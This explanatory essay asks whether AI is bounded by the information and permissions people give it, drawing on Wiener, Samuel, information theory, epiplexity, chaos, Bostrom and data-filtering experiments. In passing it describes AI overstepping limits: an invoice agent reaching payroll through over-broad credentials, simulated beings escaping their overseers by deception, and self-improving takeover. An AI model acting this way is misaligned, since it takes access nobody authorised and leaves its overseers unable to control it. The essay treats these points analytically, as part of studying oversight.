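# Is AI Limited by the Information People Give It and the Decisions They Let It Make?

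## The claim that AI can do only what people tell it and allow it to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them. For as long as the field has existed, some people have held that its machines are limited by their makers, because they work only with the information people give them and act only where people let them. If that is right, keeping AI harmless is mostly a matter of watching what information people give it and what they let it do.

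The argument contains two claims. The first, the information limit, is that an AI system can know or work out only what the information people give it allows. The second, the permission limit, is that a system can affect only the domains in which people let it act or decide. Both claims are about a system's reach, meaning what it can bring about in the world, rather than how well it does on a test.

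### The exchange in *Science*, 1960

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave a lecture in December 1959 that *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In it, he rejected the popular view that a machine can give out only what someone has put into it. He also rejected a conclusion he said people often drew from that view, that a man-made machine must stay subject to man because people can interfere or change the policy at any time. Much of his evidence came from a program that played checkers.

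Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the program. As Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* explained in 1959, it looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and chose the best move on the assumption that the opponent would reply as well as possible. The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures some feature of the board, and each w is the weight the program gives to that feature. Samuel supplied the rules, a list of features that might matter, and a preference for winning sooner and losing later, which he called a sense of direction. For most features he supplied neither the weight nor its sign, so the program started with no information about whether a given feature was good or bad for it. As it played, it compared the score it first gave a position with the score it got by looking ahead, and it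 adjusted the weights based on the difference. The new information came from the rules, whose consequences the first score did not reflect.

In an early series of 28 games, one copy of Samuel's program kept changing its weights while it played a second copy whose weights changed less often. Its play was extremely poor in the first seven games, but by the last seven observers described it as a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that the program could learn in eight or ten hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control of the man who has made them".

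Samuel answered in September that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", barring the odd malfunction (extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener, to the contrary" included. Samuel held that any intention the machine seems to have is the programmer's own, or is derived from it by rules the programmer wrote.

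Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly about what counts as putting something into a program, and hardly at all about what the program had done. Samuel had a good case that its purpose came from him. He had fixed by hand the rule that having more pieces is good, and he noted that if he had reversed this rule, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers. He had also tried scoring positions by abstract measures that ignored the usual concepts of the game, but none of them worked. Wiener had the better case about skill, because Samuel's instructions did not contain the weights the program used to beat him.

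This one program is limited evidence either way. After its 28 games it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. *Arthur Samuel* (McCarthy and Feigenbaum, 1990) records that it later beat the Connecticut state champion, but that was a single game. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* includes the judgement that the program "never lived up to the billing that it received".

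Samuel was defending an idea more than a century old. In notes published in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people know how to order it to perform. Alan Turing discussed this as an objection to machine intelligence in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He replied that machines often surprised him, and that anyone who thinks they cannot is assuming that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, and he expected that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside.

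*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reports Samuel's answer to the point about surprise. He held that the program beat him without using any information or technique unknown or unknowable to man. It had a better memory, made no slips, and did in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. His argument has some merit, and a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, is an exact statement of a related point. But if the machine acts this afternoon, it helps little that a person could have worked out its move in some years. Wiener had already granted that people may be able to understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but he worried about how long that would take.

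Samuel also admitted one apparent exception. He said people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain, with connections that grow stronger when they lead to success, and that such a machine might act independently of people. Burck reports that Samuel thought this about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Today's leading AI systems were developed in a similar way. They are artificial neural networks, only loosely modelled on brain cells, but training sets the strengths of their connections, and no programmer writes out how they should proceed. Samuel's argument that a person must first understand how to do a thing before a machine can do it was about programs whose steps a programmer does write out.

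Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nineteen years later, in comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

### The argument as premises

Modern versions usually drop the talk of genies and wills. People choose where to allow AI and where to bar it, and they pick the data that train it, according to Axios' *In the AI revolution, humans make all the key choices*, an article of July 2023 which concludes that people set all of AI's potentials and limits. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

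1. A system's capability comes from information that people supply.
2. A system has effects only in domains that people have opened to it.
3. People choose what to supply and what to open.
4. So people set the ceiling both on what a system is able to do and on what it actually does.

Premise 1 is the information limit and premise 2 is the permission limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" relies on a version of premise 2 in which institutions open domains slowly. Premise 3 deserves more attention than it gets. "People" here includes a company that trains a model, a customer who installs it and an employee who pastes a password into it, who do not consult one another. People can also set a ceiling without knowing how high it is. Samuel set his program's ceiling, in the sense that he built everything it learned from, and it turned out to be higher than his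 own ability.

Premise 3 could also be true even if people choose badly which decisions to let AI make. One fear Burck listed in 1964 was that computers would be so good at making certain neat decisions that people would hand over the important ones too, including moral and social decisions. The permission limit would still hold in that case, but it would not protect anyone.

The limits on what an AI is told and what it is allowed to do are independent. A model could learn from most of the published literature on drugs but only be able to display text on one pharmacist's screen. It would have a great deal of information and almost no permission to act. Wiener describes the reverse case, a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum output. Its controller runs the whole plant but has no information about the market for bottles, so it may bankrupt the owner with unsalable stock before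 he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An examination score is therefore evidence about a system's information, and a list of the accounts it can open is evidence about its permissions, but we can infer almost nothing about one limit from evidence about the other.

The information an AI has and the permissions it is given can affect each other. A system allowed to search the internet or run an experiment can collect information that people didn't give it, and a system that learns about a weak password can use it to gain access nobody meant to allow.

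### How a language model gets information, and how it acts

Most of the present argument is about language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It gets information in roughly three ways.

Pretraining comes first. Developers collect pretraining data, a large body of mostly human-written text, cut it into short pieces called tokens, and have the network predict each token from those before it. They measure the error like this:

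loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. The network learns things like what a verb is or where Paris is without anyone telling it, to the extent that they help it predict text. Developers who do not want a model to learn some subject can remove the relevant material from the pretraining data, which is called data filtering.

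Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task instead of imitating examples, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Axios notes that low-paid workers in developing countries often rate the output. An automatic check, called a verifier, tests whether an answer is right, using for example the rules of a game, a test suite for software or a proof checker for mathematics. With a verifier, people supply a way of recognising a right answer without supplying the answer. Self-play is the special case in which a system generates its own experience by playing against itself, as the two copies of Samuel's program did.

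The last way is retrieval, which gives a model information while it works, through a search tool, a database or a supplied document. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. It can therefore counteract data filtering, because a model that never learned a fact may still be able to look it up.

A language model on its own only produces text. In the simplest arrangement, a person reads the text and decides what to do about it. Developers can also connect the model to tools. The model then writes a request in an agreed format, an ordinary program carries out the request (runs some code, sends an email, queries a database), and the result comes back to the model as more text. An agent is an AI system that repeats this process many times, taking a series of actions with little or no human approval of each one.

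Tools let a model affect things and also give it information. A model that runs code and reads the output learns something that may not have been in any document. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, cautioning against inflated ideas of machine learning, wrote that AI programs and robots do not wander around in the world ready to learn about whatever they find, and that engineers achieve each success by carefully preparing the problem and the data. That description fits his examples, which include fraud detection at PayPal. It fits less well for an agent with a search tool and a week to work, though somebody still had to build the agent and start it.

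### What "supplied by people" can mean

Whether the information limit is true depends heavily on what counts as supplying information. People who argue about it tend to slide between three meanings:

- **Examples.** People supply worked examples of the task itself, such as games by masters or code by programmers.
- **Records.** People supply anything that anyone has written down or otherwise recorded, whether or not it concerns the task.
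- **Contact.** People supply any contact with the world that they arranged, including the rules of a game, a reward, a camera or a laboratory instrument.

If "supplied" means given as examples, the claim that AI is limited to what people supply has been false since the 1950s. Samuel says that he consistently resisted the temptation to give his checkers program standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play, and it still came to play better than he did. However, McCarthy and Feigenbaum say in their obituary of Samuel that the learning program used *Lee's Guide to Checkers*, a book of annotated games, to adjust its criteria until it chose the experts' moves as often as possible. The 1959 program could already follow book games, but Samuel wrote that he gave no weight to the presumption that the book moves were best. The obituary covers his work up to the late 1960s, so the two accounts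 probably describe different versions. The evidence against the limit is the games the program played between two copies of itself, which required no examples from masters.

If "supplied" means that people provide a machine's contact with the world, the limit almost certainly holds, because everything a machine detects reaches it through equipment built by people or by machines that trace back to people. In this sense, Samuel's remark that to believe otherwise is to believe in magic is true. But the limit is weak and offers no reassurance, because it allows any discovery made through an instrument. For example, the craftsmen who made the glass for Galileo's telescope helped supply his contact with Jupiter, but nobody would say that they supplied his discovery of its moons.

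The records meaning is the useful one, because it can be true of one task and false of another, and because people can test it. They can remove records and see what a model can no longer do. They can also see whether systems fail at tasks that lack adequate records, or learn them through trial and reward. The definition of the information limit depends heavily on the word "allows", because records can allow conclusions that no one has drawn. Suppose that one published paper shows that a substance lowers some quantity in the blood, another shows that a disease raises it, and no one has read both. The records then allow the inference that the substance might treat the disease, even though no person knows this. So even a system that never got beyond human records could get beyond human knowledge, and how far depends on reasoning and cost as much as on data.

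### What "allowed" can mean

"Allowed" can also have broader or narrower meanings: what an AI is authorised to do, what it can technically reach, or what is physically possible for it. Suppose a company sets an agent to sort the invoices in one folder and, to save time, gives it an employee's account that also opens the payroll. The agent is authorised to work only in that folder, but it can technically reach the payroll and anything else that the account, the network and its own skill let it open. What is physically possible for it is broader still and includes anything a computer with a network connection could in principle bring about.

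An agent may be able to access the payroll even if nobody has authorised it to. If the permission limit means that AI cannot do anything without authorisation, one agent that steps outside its instructions is enough to refute it. The limit could instead mean that a system cannot do anything that the machines and power lines people have built give it no physical means of doing. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether AI can do things people haven't authorised.

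The useful meaning of "allow" is technical reach, because the limit then depends on credentials, network connections, approval steps and machinery, all of which people can inspect and change. People can also get these wrong, as the company with the payroll did, and the AI can then act in a domain whether or not anyone decided to open it. Technical reach can also fall short of what people authorise. Factory owners would have been glad to allow the automatic factory, but Samuel pointed out in 1981 that it had come much more slowly than Wiener expected. He attributed the delay to the difficulty of connecting computers to the real world, above all through vision.

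Even a well-drawn boundary needs someone who can tell when to redraw it, and Wiener's lecture holds up best on this point. He argued that human control works by feedback, so we need the information to know when to stop a machine as well as the means to stop it. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he no longer senses the position of his body. An owner who can switch off an agent at any moment, but who learns what it did from next month's accounts, is in much the same state, because limits on the agent's permissions protect him only to the extent that he knows what it is doing.

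## What theory says about working things out from limited information

The information limit has an exact counterpart in information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information you gain by learning how a fair coin landed. The mutual information between two quantities X and W, written I(X;W), is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces your uncertainty about W.

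Let W be some fact about the world, X the data people have collected about it, and Y anything a machine works out from X without taking another look at the world. The data processing inequality is then:

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

The machine's conclusions can't hold more information about W than the data did. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is true whether the machine follows fixed steps or includes some randomness. It is also true however intelligent the machine is, and for a person who reads the same data.

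Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a sensor that is right 90% of the time reports heads. Before the report you were missing 1 bit. Now you are 90% sure, and the uncertainty you have left is:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The report therefore carried about 0.53 bits about the coin. However long a machine spends copying the report, averaging the copies or analysing them, it will still have only those 0.53 bits. A second sensor adds information if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The two sensors agree 82% of the time, and when they do, you can be almost 99% sure of the result. When they disagree, the other 18% of the time, you are as unsure as you were before either report. On average that leaves about 0.26 bits of uncertainty, so the two reports together carry about 0.74 bits.

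The second sensor matters more to the argument about AI than the inequality does. The ceiling of 0.53 applies to a machine that has no further contact with the coin. An agent that can query a database or order a blood test can get another reading, which raises its ceiling even if it is no cleverer. So the inequality supports the claim that AI is limited by the information people give it when they restrict the system to a fixed set of records, but gives that claim much less support when the system has tools.

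Even for a sealed system, the inequality limits the machine's conclusions to the information in the data, not to what people have already worked out from it. A machine could find a treatment implied by two papers that nobody had read together without violating the inequality, because the implication is already in X.

### How a page of rules can teach people something

The rules of chess fit on a page. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without any human games, became better at it than any person, and people have learned from its play. Finzi and colleagues say that such a program learns ideas about openings, the relative values of the pieces in different positions, tactics and high-level strategy. These take up megabytes in the program's weights, and it is hard to say where they all came from when the rules are so short.

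Shannon's theory gives a strange answer. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so someone with unlimited time to calculate would have no uncertainty left for AlphaZero to reduce. The other standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, gives nearly the same answer. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. For any computable procedure f,

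K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. If x is the rules and f is AlphaZero's learning procedure, both are short, so the megabytes of weights that come out have a short description too. By either measure AlphaZero learned next to nothing, which Finzi and colleagues say is clearly missing the mark.

They trace the trouble to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power, which is close to the one Turing objected to in 1950. Finzi and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with one who has a limited amount of time, T. Suppose you want to send this observer some data X in as few bits as possible. You could send a program P that predicts the data, followed by whatever corrections the predictions need. The expected length of the whole message is:

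|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average length of the corrections. Of all the programs that run within the time T, let P* be the one that makes the message shortest. Then the two definitions are:

- **Epiplexity:** S_T(X) = |P*|, the structure that this observer can learn from the data.
- **Time-bounded entropy:** H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that still looks random to this observer.

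The string 01010101… has very little entropy or epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. A long run of coin tosses has a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity, since there's nothing to learn except that it is random. A collection of animal photographs has some of both, but shuffling the pixels destroys the structure and leaves only randomness.

The amount of information in something now depends on how much computing time the observer has, and pseudorandom generators are the clearest example. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a seed of k random bits into a much longer string of n bits, so that no reasonably fast program can tell the string from coin tosses. A program is reasonably fast if its running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so for that observer the string holds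 only k bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a fast observer it holds almost n. If a fixed calculation turns a 256-bit seed into a million-bit string, the string holds 256 bits of information for the observer with unlimited time and nearly a million for the fast one.

The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers rely on but nobody has proved. The information is also the useless kind, because a generator's output has almost no epiplexity. The theorems about useful structure are much weaker. On a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. They describe this growth as very modest, and their proof doesn't produce an example.

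Most of the evidence that computation can create something worth learning is therefore experimental. Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based only on its own state and its two neighbours'. They ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, using almost identical programs that needed the same amount of computing. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly mastered rule 15, which gave them little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random for them. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high.

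### Whether a model can learn more than its data's authors used

Finzi and colleagues dispute a common view in machine learning, that a model can at best reproduce the process that generated its training data. On that view, a model trained on human writing shouldn't be able to surpass the people who wrote it. They use an example from Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders of OpenAI. A model that can predict the criminal's name when it appears near the end of a murder mystery must have worked out who did it from the evidence. The author may never have done so, because an author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues.

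They built two simple versions of this situation. In one, they started rule 30 from a random row of 32 cells, hid h of the cells from the model, and asked it to predict the row after four steps. The model's error eventually settled at h bits, but the computing power it needed grew exponentially with h, as you would expect if it had learned to try every possible setting of the hidden cells and discard the ones that didn't fit. The program that generated the data did no such search. In the other version, the data were sequences of eight symbols, generated from a table of how likely each symbol is to follow each other symbol. The model saw only part of the table. It learned to use that part and estimate the rest from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data didn't estimate anything.

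This is decent evidence against the idea that a model can only imitate the process behind its data, though the settings are simplified and a paragraph of English is very unlike a row of cells. The rule 30 experiment is also a small example of the data processing inequality. Training gave the model a skill that the source of its data lacked, but it never pushed the error below h bits, because the hidden cells were random and nothing the model saw in advance revealed them.

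Having too little computing power can even force a model to learn more. When Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the final state of a run of rule 54 directly, the models had to learn more and more about the patterns that drift across the row and what happens when they collide. A model that worked through the steps one at a time did worse at first. Past a certain amount of computing it suddenly did better, apparently because it had found the short brute-force solution, and the measured epiplexity dropped. AlphaZero is probably more like the models that predicted the final state directly, since maxims about rooks and open files are shortcuts that only players who can't calculate the whole game need.

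Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity using neural networks, because nobody can search every possible program for the best one. Their quick method measures the area between a model's falling loss curve and its final loss. They say this method isn't rigorous, and its estimates are usually several times larger than those from a more careful method that takes two to ten times as long. The two methods ranked their datasets similarly, but the researchers don't guarantee that this will always happen.

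High epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task either. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. The position-first data had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were clearly better at judging who was ahead, but they matched the others on chess puzzles.

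One result supports an information limit. Using published formulas for how a model's loss falls with more data and computing, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the structure a model can extract from a fixed dataset of D tokens approaches a ceiling as computing grows. The ceiling is proportional to D^(1−β), where β, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly more data reduces the loss. Doubling the data therefore less than doubles the ceiling. They add that vastly more computing might allow a much simpler description of the data, such as a simulation of the physics that produced it, but that no physically possible observer could run it.

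### Three frames of a falling apple

The rules of chess settle every question about the game, but observations of the world settle far less about it. People disagree about how much a very intelligent reasoner could work out from a few observations. The best-known statement of the view that it could work out a great deal is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI.

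In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards, and one day the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After about a month and a half, the people have 4,194,304 bits, which they arrange as a grid. After years of work, their two main theories are that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and from its first 128 bits the people can tell that the objects have moved slightly and that the automaton theories are wrong. By the third grid, they are correcting their theory of the physics.

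Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his senses efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit. Each new bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message holds no more information than its compressed version, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it doesn't correlate with. But he objects when people assume that because a quantity has a bound, the bound must be near the scale they're used to. He gives the example of a supernova, whose power output is bounded but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect you.

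A 640 by 480 colour frame at 24 bits per pixel has over 7 million bits, and the main equations of physics fit on a sheet of paper. If a theory takes a few thousand bits to state, then a few thousand bits of evidence could in principle be enough to identify it. But those bits have to differ depending on whether the theory is true, and most of the bits in a picture of an apple don't.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal gave roughly that reply in a long 2023 essay about this passage. titotal grants that the first few frames would rule out many possible worlds. From two or three of them, a superintelligence might infer that three-dimensional objects exist and can accelerate. After that the returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 contains little that wasn't in the first 20.

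Many theories also predict exactly the same frames. The apple might speed up because masses attract each other, because the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To choose the theory about masses, the reasoner must suppose that something off-screen is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything it can see. It can't test this theory by watching two apples, because the attraction between them is too weak. titotal calculates that two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times as hard. (titotal makes the resulting acceleration ten times too small, but even at the correct acceleration, each apple would move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds.) Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between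 objects on Earth, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the air. titotal's two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer graphics made by programs that include neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly talking about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be a hypothesis under direct consideration, while titotal argues against the view that the frames would make it likely. titotal has a fair point that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the right equations. If the superintelligence simply lists every short theory, general relativity is on its list before the webcam is turned on, and the frames of the apple contribute nothing. If the frames are supposed to favour general relativity over its rivals, titotal's objections are good, and I know of no answer to them that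 works with only three frames.

The best defence of Yudkowsky is that the apple's existence is evidence about the laws of physics. A world with only Newton's laws would probably have no chemistry and so no apples, and a reasoner with enough computing power might work this out. But it would first have to know that the picture came from a camera pointing at a real apple, and a theory that covers cameras, planets and fruit takes far more bits to state than the law of gravity.

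An early attempt to support the claim with a real program failed. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that a program had discovered physical laws only after its makers told it to look for conserved quantities, which was good advice in that situation. In what appears to be his reply, Yudkowsky agreed that the result didn't support what he had said about superintelligence, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". A fairer test would use worlds with unfamiliar laws, so that a model couldn't just remember the answer. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, addresses whether AI systems can infer new rules or only simple consequences of what they have already seen.

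Even a complete set of physical laws would leave out most of what people want to know. The laws describe how things change, but not which things exist. Physics allows many kinds of living cell, and the ones in a human liver are the result of billions of years of accidents. Even a superintelligence would have to examine those cells to find out how they work, though it might need far fewer experiments than people do.

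The events of Yudkowsky's story fit this better than its moral does. The people turn out to be living in a simulation that the aliens run, and they eventually escape by using the aliens' experimental results and access the aliens gave them, rather than by studying grids. They persuade the aliens to give them Internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, and trick someone into mixing vials that arrive in the mail.

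### Predictions that no amount of intelligence can improve much

Some things are hard to predict even with the right theory and good data. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an article for the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos limits what any mind that obeys the laws of physics can predict. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example, and the article says that after about 10 days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

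Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every day. If the initial error is e, as a fraction of the error that would make the forecast worthless, then the forecast lasts for this many days:

t = log₂(1/e)

If the initial measurements of the weather are off by one part in a thousand, a forecast can reach about 10 days ahead. Each millionfold improvement in precision adds about 20 days, until the measurements reach the scale of atoms, where quantum uncertainty prevents any further improvement. Heninger and Johnson say the accuracy of weather forecasts seems to have improved linearly, and they guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power has been working on an exponentially harder problem.

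The argument from chaos is a better case for a hard limit than arguments about falling apples, because it doesn't depend on how the reasoner works. But it doesn't rule out every kind of prediction. Heninger and Johnson point out that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict its course, as with climate and weather, and that a superintelligence could be better at this than people are. In some systems, the statistics also change unpredictably, so they can't be predicted either.

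This limit on forecasting also matters less to a system that can keep measuring, because chaos is a serious obstacle mainly to plans that can't be corrected along the way. A ship's captain doesn't need to forecast every wave in a crossing, because he can look at the sea again in the morning. Likewise, an agent that gets new data every day and has permission to change course would never need the 30-day forecast.

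Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the human brain might make people harder to manipulate, since a manipulator benefits from knowing how its target will respond. They have evidence that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but they say it is an open question whether the whole brain does. Con artists can deceive people without predicting everything they will say, so any protection that chaos provides is probably partial.

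### Benthall's argument that a system can't think its way to better predictions

Chaos limits particular subjects. Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to find a limit on prediction in general in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). His target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI system that improves its own intelligence faster and faster until it can take over the world. Bostrom's model of this is:

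rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a smarter system puts more effort into improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might also rise, because a system would make the easy improvements first. If both rise in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate instead of exploding.

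He then asks how recalcitrant prediction is, on the grounds that most of the abilities Bostrom worries about, such as hacking and manipulating people, depend on it. He models a predictor as something that applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

Such a predictor can improve in four ways:

| What improves | What limits it, according to Benthall |
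|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | It can't be better than perfect |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware |
| Prior, P(H), the probability before any data | The system has no intelligent way to change it |
| Data | No fixed limit, but the system must interact with the world to get more |

Benthall concludes that a system can't get far by rewriting its own code and would need better hardware and, above all, better data. He therefore thinks people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and computers. His argument is close to the information limit, but he usefully adds that the limit depends on the system's surroundings. He says that his is "not a decisive argument".

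Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* found two large gaps in it. One wrote that Benthall had shown only that improvement must stop somewhere, which hardly anyone disputes, and that this is not reassuring if it stops far above human ability. Another objected that reasoning is more than repeated use of Bayes' theorem, since otherwise people would differ only in how fast they think and how much data they have. This commenter argued that much of the skill lies in approximating P(D|H) well with limited data and memory, which requires simple and accurate models of the world, and that a system can learn good priors from experience, so they don't depend only on luck.

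AlphaZero illustrates what Benthall's model leaves out. It started with only the rules of chess and received no outside data about the game while it trained. On Benthall's list, nearly all of its progress counts as more accurate calculation. Accuracy can't go beyond perfect, but improving it was enough to take the program from random moves to well past the best human players.

Benthall's point about data is stronger. The commenter who raised the problem of approximation agreed that a system must eventually stop improving without new data, and thought that strict limits on data would probably slow an intelligence explosion. But they added that a system with internet access would have far more data than it could process in any reasonable time. Such a system would not run short of data on many subjects for a long time, though it would run short sooner on subjects the internet barely covers.

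### Whether chess is a misleading example

Many of these arguments rely on chess, so it matters whether the world is anything like it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that it isn't in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in late 2023. He says computers' success at chess has misled people, including Bostrom. Chess is a game of perfect information, meaning both players can see everything relevant, and its rules are simple and leave nothing to chance. A chess program can therefore always get better with more computing power and better algorithms. Lee says translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge.

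Lee gives the example of a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks. Another 180 wouldn't give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because they would mostly repeat what she already knows. He suspected that AI systems would likewise level off near human ability on many tasks once they reached the frontier of human knowledge. To go further, they would need to use trial and error, as Thomas Edison did when he tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb.

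A reader replied under the article that there is no sharp line between chess and the world. Chess has too many games for a computer to search them all, so chess programs already depend on rough judgements that people learned from experience, such as the rule that a rook is worth five pawns. Computers have also done well at games with hidden information. The reader cites AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft better than almost all people, and OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2. In such games a player assigns probabilities to what the opponent might be doing and chooses the move with the best expected result.

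The reader is right that hidden information doesn't by itself stop a computer from planning. But a program can play StarCraft, like chess, millions of times and find out who won each game, and the rules fully describe the game's world. A general can't replay a campaign, and a simulated campaign is only as good as the knowledge used to build the simulator. Lee's argument would have been stronger if he had emphasized this difference.

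Another reader questioned the textbook example, arguing that one person who could reach the frontier of every field at once would probably have a lot of new ideas, because academic fields have little to do with each other and it takes about ten years to reach the edge of even a narrow one. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI must level off where human knowledge does. The student's extra 180 books are useless if they are all about physics, but they could help if some are about chemistry.

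Lee also argues that much valuable knowledge isn't in any public dataset, but in people's heads and the private databases of organisations around the world. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point in 1945 about the knowledge that central planners lack. Lee expects rocket companies to have the best AI for designing rockets, and he doubts that defence contractors would share what they know with a rogue AI. But to have such a system, a rocket company has to let the AI read its files. The argument then depends on what the company lets the system access and whether anyone is watching, rather than on what an AI can work out.

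In an interview, Lee raised the point about trial and error with Bostrom, who had imagined a superintelligence designing microscopic machines. Lee thought this would take years of physical experiments and a lot of human help. Bostrom agreed that it was a challenge, but said a smarter designer could search a huge range of possible designs for one that would work despite the uncertainties, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them.

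Engineers do something like this when they leave a safety margin, and it would let a system manage with fewer experiments. But a designer has to know roughly how large the uncertainties are to choose a design that tolerates them. Lego bricks, for example, click into place because people who had handled a lot of plastic worked out the shape they needed.

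## Experiments that keep information from a model

Researchers can use data filtering to test the information limit. They remove one subject from the training data, train a model on the rest, and test it on that subject. This is relevant to the records meaning of "supplied", because the model gets no documents about the subject except any that the researchers missed. If the limit holds, the model should do about as well as someone guessing until somebody gives it the missing material.

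Most of these experiments aim to make models ignorant of dangerous subjects, rather than merely unwilling to discuss them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they can't recall the copies. People can retrain those copies, which tends to undo the restraint that developers add at the end of training.

### Models that never read about a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (roughly, its weights), on 550 billion tokens. One model got unfiltered data, and the others got data filtered to remove biology relevant to biological weapons. The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions mostly about viruses and laboratory techniques, which covers related but fairly harmless facts rather than actual weapons knowledge.

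Their filter had two stages. The first counted technical words in each document, using a list that a language model had extracted from thousands of papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these words, more than nine in ten of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to a second, much smaller model trained to tell papers on the withheld subject from ordinary biology. A leaflet about hand-washing might pass this second stage even though it mentions pathogens. The filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

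The strong version of the filter skips the second stage and discards every document with two or more listed words. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of the pretraining data. Random guessing would score 25% on either of the biology tests below. The harder test doesn't show the model the answer options, and the researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each one.

| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
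|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Two-stage filter | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

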